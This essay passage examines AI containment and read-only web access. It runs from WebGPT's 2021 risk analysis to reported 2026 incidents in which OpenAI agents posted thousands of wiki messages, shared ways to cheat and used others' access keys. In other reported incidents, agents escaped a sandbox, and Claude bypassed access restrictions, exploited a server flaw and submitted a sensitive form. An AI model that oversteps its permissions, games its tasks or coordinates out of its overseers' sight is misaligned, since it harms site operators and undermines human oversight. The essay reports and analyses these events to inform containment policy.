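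In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, to use a text-based browser. At each step, the model received a written summary containing the question, the text of the current page and a few other details. It then had to respond with a command, such as running a search, following a numbered link, scrolling, quoting a passage or finishing. The browser ignored any other output. After browsing, the model wrote an answer using the passages it had quoted.

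People preferred the best model's answers 56% of the time over those of the humans who had demonstrated the browser, and 69% of the time over the highest-voted answers on Reddit, where most of the questions came from.

WebGPT had much less freedom than an AI that can send the "arbitrary GET commands" Yudkowsky had warned about in 2002. It could not enter web addresses, so it could open only pages linked from search results or other pages. But it could freely word the queries it sent to Microsoft's search engine, Bing. A system trying to send a message could therefore have written it to Microsoft in plain English, while other websites would have received only its choice of links.

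### Why the risk seemed low

Nakano and colleagues thought there was a "very low" risk that WebGPT would exploit the side effects of its actions. The model could only run searches and follow existing links, so it had no direct way to edit Wikipedia, for example. They accepted that a capable enough system might gain more permissions, but WebGPT seemed far too weak to do so. They cited a science-fiction novel for this possibility, which suggests there was little real experience to draw on.

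The first part of this argument depends on how other people build their websites. Google's accelerator had shown in 2005 that following a link can delete a page, and OpenAI acknowledged that links can have side effects. The danger was probably small, because many of the most harmful links are behind a login and WebGPT had no command for logging in. The second part holds only until models improve.

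The paper also warned about training. The people who demonstrated how to use the browser would not have edited Wikipedia to support an answer, so a model that only imitated them would be unlikely to do so. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model tries things out and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. WebGPT's score came from a second model that predicted which answers people would prefer, based on the question, the answer and its references. Each reference gave a quoted passage and the title and domain name of its page, but not who had written the passage.

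If a model that could fill in web forms happened to add a convenient sentence to a Wikipedia article and then quoted it, its answer would appear to have a reliable source. The answer would score higher, and training would make the model more likely to do the same again, even if it had no wish to deceive people. Nakano and colleagues thought reinforcement learning would probably strengthen such behaviour if the model ever happened to try it.

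The best WebGPT model produced 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score, without using reinforcement learning. This method doesn't change the model, but it would still favour an answer with a planted source. It could also take 6,400 browsing actions to answer one question, since each of the 64 attempts can use up to 100.

Nakano and colleagues concluded that the more capable a model is, the stronger the evidence of safety developers should have before giving it web access, even during training. They suggested tripwire tests to catch early any attempt by a model to exploit its access, but did not specify how much evidence would be enough or who should judge it.

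### Objections to WebGPT

In an online discussion of the project, one reader objected that OpenAI had simply let GPT-3 interact with the open internet, which is what people usually mean by letting an AI out of the box. Another pointed out that limiting the model to GET and HEAD requests was a weaker safeguard than it seemed, because many websites do "all sorts of stuff" in response to a GET. The broader complaint was that the organisations likely to build advanced AI don't practise boxing, and that anyone who proposes boxing should admit this.

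Others were less surprised. They replied that OpenAI's business was building more capable AI, and that GPT-3 was nowhere near a general intelligence that would need to be contained.

That reply is a reasonable defence of the 2021 decision, but it doesn't cover what would happen with later models. WebGPT would have been a harmless early experiment if developers demanded more evidence as their models improved, but a bad precedent if they got used to giving models web access.

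### Thousands of posts on public wikis

In spring 2026, OpenAI agents working on web look-up tasks left thousands of posts on public websites, though they were apparently meant only to read. Most of the known posts were on DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit.

The incident became public on 4 September, when Reuters published *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter. The article reported that the agents had made more than 15,000 edits to the wiki, starting in May. They had used it as a message board to exchange advice on their tasks, including ways to cheat.

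Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher, had found the edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents. About half of the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, and much of the traffic came from a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. Von Arx doubted that OpenAI had meant its agents to write on the open internet at all.

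The wiki's moderator started deleting pages in June, but the agents kept posting. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the activity as undetected until late August, which is true only of the wider public. The posts stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses connected with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). The researchers took this to mean that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down.

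Researchers soon found more sites that the agents had reached. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher. On simple text-sharing sites, agents had exchanged over 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. They had also used other people's access keys to get public crime figures from an FBI website, but they had not broken into a private database.

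One case closely resembles the public view counter discussed earlier. Agents requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, and some of their queries ended up in a log that anyone could read, even though the agents were only requesting a page.

### OpenAI's confirmation and its framework

OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, the day after the Reuters story. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) quotes the company as saying the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that an AI's developers did not intend.

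The statement left out what OpenAI had known and when. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that officials had known for weeks. They were then dealing with a July break-in at Hugging Face by agents that had escaped from a sandbox. That break-in was a failure of isolation, not of read-only access. Four people said that some inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

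OpenAI also promised a framework for disclosing such incidents and published one on 16 September. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose misalignment. It came with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

The framework is voluntary. Before it appeared, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that US transparency laws would not cover these events. Congressman Pat Ryan said that he and his colleague Greg Casar asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer. OpenAI's promise to disclose more was an improvement, but the company still decides what is worth reporting.

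### The gap in the European rules

OpenAI's complaint about missing standards was only partly fair, because it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety chapter has applied since August 2025. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Both periods start when the company becomes aware of the incident.

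A dormant wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly belong in either group. The Next Web, which puts the number of posts at about 18,000, concludes that the European rules have the same gap OpenAI described. Those rules don't clearly cover misalignment that causes neither a security incident nor measurable harm.

OpenAI sent the European Commission a report about the wiki. The Commission confirmed this on 7 September but would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether it came before the press coverage. Reports under the code go to the EU's AI Office and to national authorities, not to the public, so even a prompt report would not necessarily have warned the owners of other small wikis.

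Benton (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*, reports that some members of the European Parliament urged the AI Office to use its new powers against the risks from agents instead of letting companies report on themselves. The wiki incident supports their case, since outside researchers brought it to public attention.

### What Wikimedia found

News of the agents prompted the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, to check its own sites. It published the results on 5 October in a statement by Selena Deckelmann. The foundation said it "believes" OpenAI operated the agents behind the activity. OpenAI did not respond to Greig's request for comment (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*).

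The agents had edited Wikimedia's wikis without the approval its rules require for automated editing. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the foundation as saying that the edits were not on pages visible to general readers and that almost all were tests. The foundation called some of the edits potentially malicious. Agents also tried and failed to misuse a public note-taking tool that the foundation hosts.

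In 2021, Nakano and colleagues gave the example that a model with more access might edit Wikipedia to plant sources supporting its answers. OpenAI's agents apparently did edit Wikimedia's sites five years later, but nothing in the foundation's findings suggests that they did so for this purpose.

The agents' reading may have done more damage than their edits. They made millions of automated requests, crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of data queries. The foundation thinks this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026) identifies the affected service as the Wikidata Query Service, which answers questions from Wikimedia's database of facts. A read-only rule alone does not limit how many requests an agent can make.

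The foundation found no evidence that the agents had stolen information or used its sites to coordinate. Some agents had written notes about their tasks, but these did not seem to lead to any cooperation. The foundation mainly complained that staff and volunteers have to find and undo what agents do, and that many smaller sites could not afford an investigation like this one. It asked AI companies to make their agents easy to identify, so that non-profit sites can choose how the agents use their services.

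### Anthropic's report on its own models

Four days later, Anthropic described similar problems with Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
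- It got around limits in the tool that fetched pages for it.

The last two are especially relevant to read-only access because the restrictions concerned what Claude could read. Under a read-only rule, the data Claude was after would have counted as harmless input. But such a rule should prevent Claude from submitting the form, as long as the operators enforce it and don't just state it in the instructions.

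Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons for secrecy, but they mean that outsiders have to rely largely on Anthropic's assessment of the harm.

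Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). It does not appear to have announced that it has restored access. The suspension does not cover everything in the report, because some of the cases came from Anthropic's internal use of Claude rather than from evaluations. Evaluators can still test web research on a web snapshot, which has no live forms for Claude to submit.

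### How the incidents bear on the critics' premises

The critics assume that a contained system has a reason to look for gaps. The incidents of 2026 are the strongest evidence yet for this premise. In the Iowa case, the ordinary task of answering a question about cancer statistics was enough to make the agents go beyond what their developers had intended. Nobody has shown that the agents wanted freedom or power.

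These agents were also not generally superhuman, so containment problems can begin before superintelligence. But anyone can edit an open wiki, and finding one takes no special skill. The agents' success there gives critics little evidence that a much more capable system would find a gap in a one-way link or a verified kernel.

The agents of 2026 were far more capable than WebGPT, but they also differed in their training, tools and numbers, so comparing them does not show that greater ability caused the change in behavior. Nakano and colleagues had warned that reinforcement learning could strengthen the misuse of side effects. The wiki posts would fit that explanation but do not establish it, since agents might also have started posting without any earlier reward for doing so.

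The number of agents may matter as much as how capable each one is. In the toy calculation, many runs of one model might help less than expected because identical copies overlook the same things. But if one agent finds a gap and posts about it on a message board, every agent that reads the post can use it. Babcock and colleagues listed this danger in 2016 and required that simultaneous tests be unable to communicate. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge researcher who read some of the wiki messages, told Seetharaman and Satter that the greatest threat may come from "vast colluding swarms of semi-intelligent AI" rather than from one superintelligence.

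There was less support for the premise that one gap is enough. The agents' attempts on Wikimedia's note-taking tool failed, and the posts on DseWiki eventually stopped. The known consequences were mostly extra work for the people who ran the sites, though the agents may also have contributed to one outage. However, none of the agents is known to have been trying to cause serious harm, so these results don't show what an agent with that goal could have done through the same gaps.

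It also isn't clear how far the wiki incident counts as a failure of read-only access. Nolan reports that these agents had permission to use the web, unlike the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but neither she nor Seetharaman and Satter specify which types of request OpenAI's tools allowed. The tools may have been set to block everything except safe methods, in which case the posts show that the block had gaps, or OpenAI may have expected its agents only to read without enforcing it. The Wikimedia outage is easier to interpret, because heavy reading can overload a service even when a filter strictly limits the types of request.

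### Cases that nobody reported

All these conclusions come from a biased sample. The press does not report on agents that look up a figure, answer the question and stop, so its coverage makes problems with web access look more common than they are. OpenAI's agents left thousands of posts, but nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many tasks the agents attempted.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) comes closest to providing an incident rate. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, or less than one per 100 million records. But most of the records probably did not involve the internet. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, which gives about one incident per 2.3 million such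 records.

Even the second figure is weak evidence about read-only access, because all four incidents happened in hacking tests that were supposed to have no internet connection, and a configuration mistake had connected them. The search also covered only cases at least as severe as these four, so it would have excluded milder ones like most of those in the October report. A low rate can still produce many incidents if a company runs enough agents. At one incident per million runs, 100 million runs would produce about 100.

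Unnoticed incidents bias the sample in the other direction. The researchers recognised the posts on DseWiki partly because so many of the agents had put OpenAI's name in their usernames. A few posts under ordinary names would have been much harder to find. Wikimedia investigated only after reading about other sites, and most small sites have nobody who could investigate. Developers can also miss incidents, even with complete records. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and found three of its four incidents. Anthropic missed the fourth, from January 2026, because it had overlooked a set of records that also involved internet access.

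Making agents easy to identify, as Wikimedia has requested, would help correct both biases. Site owners could then count harmless visits as well as harmful ones, without relying on agents that happen to sign their posts.
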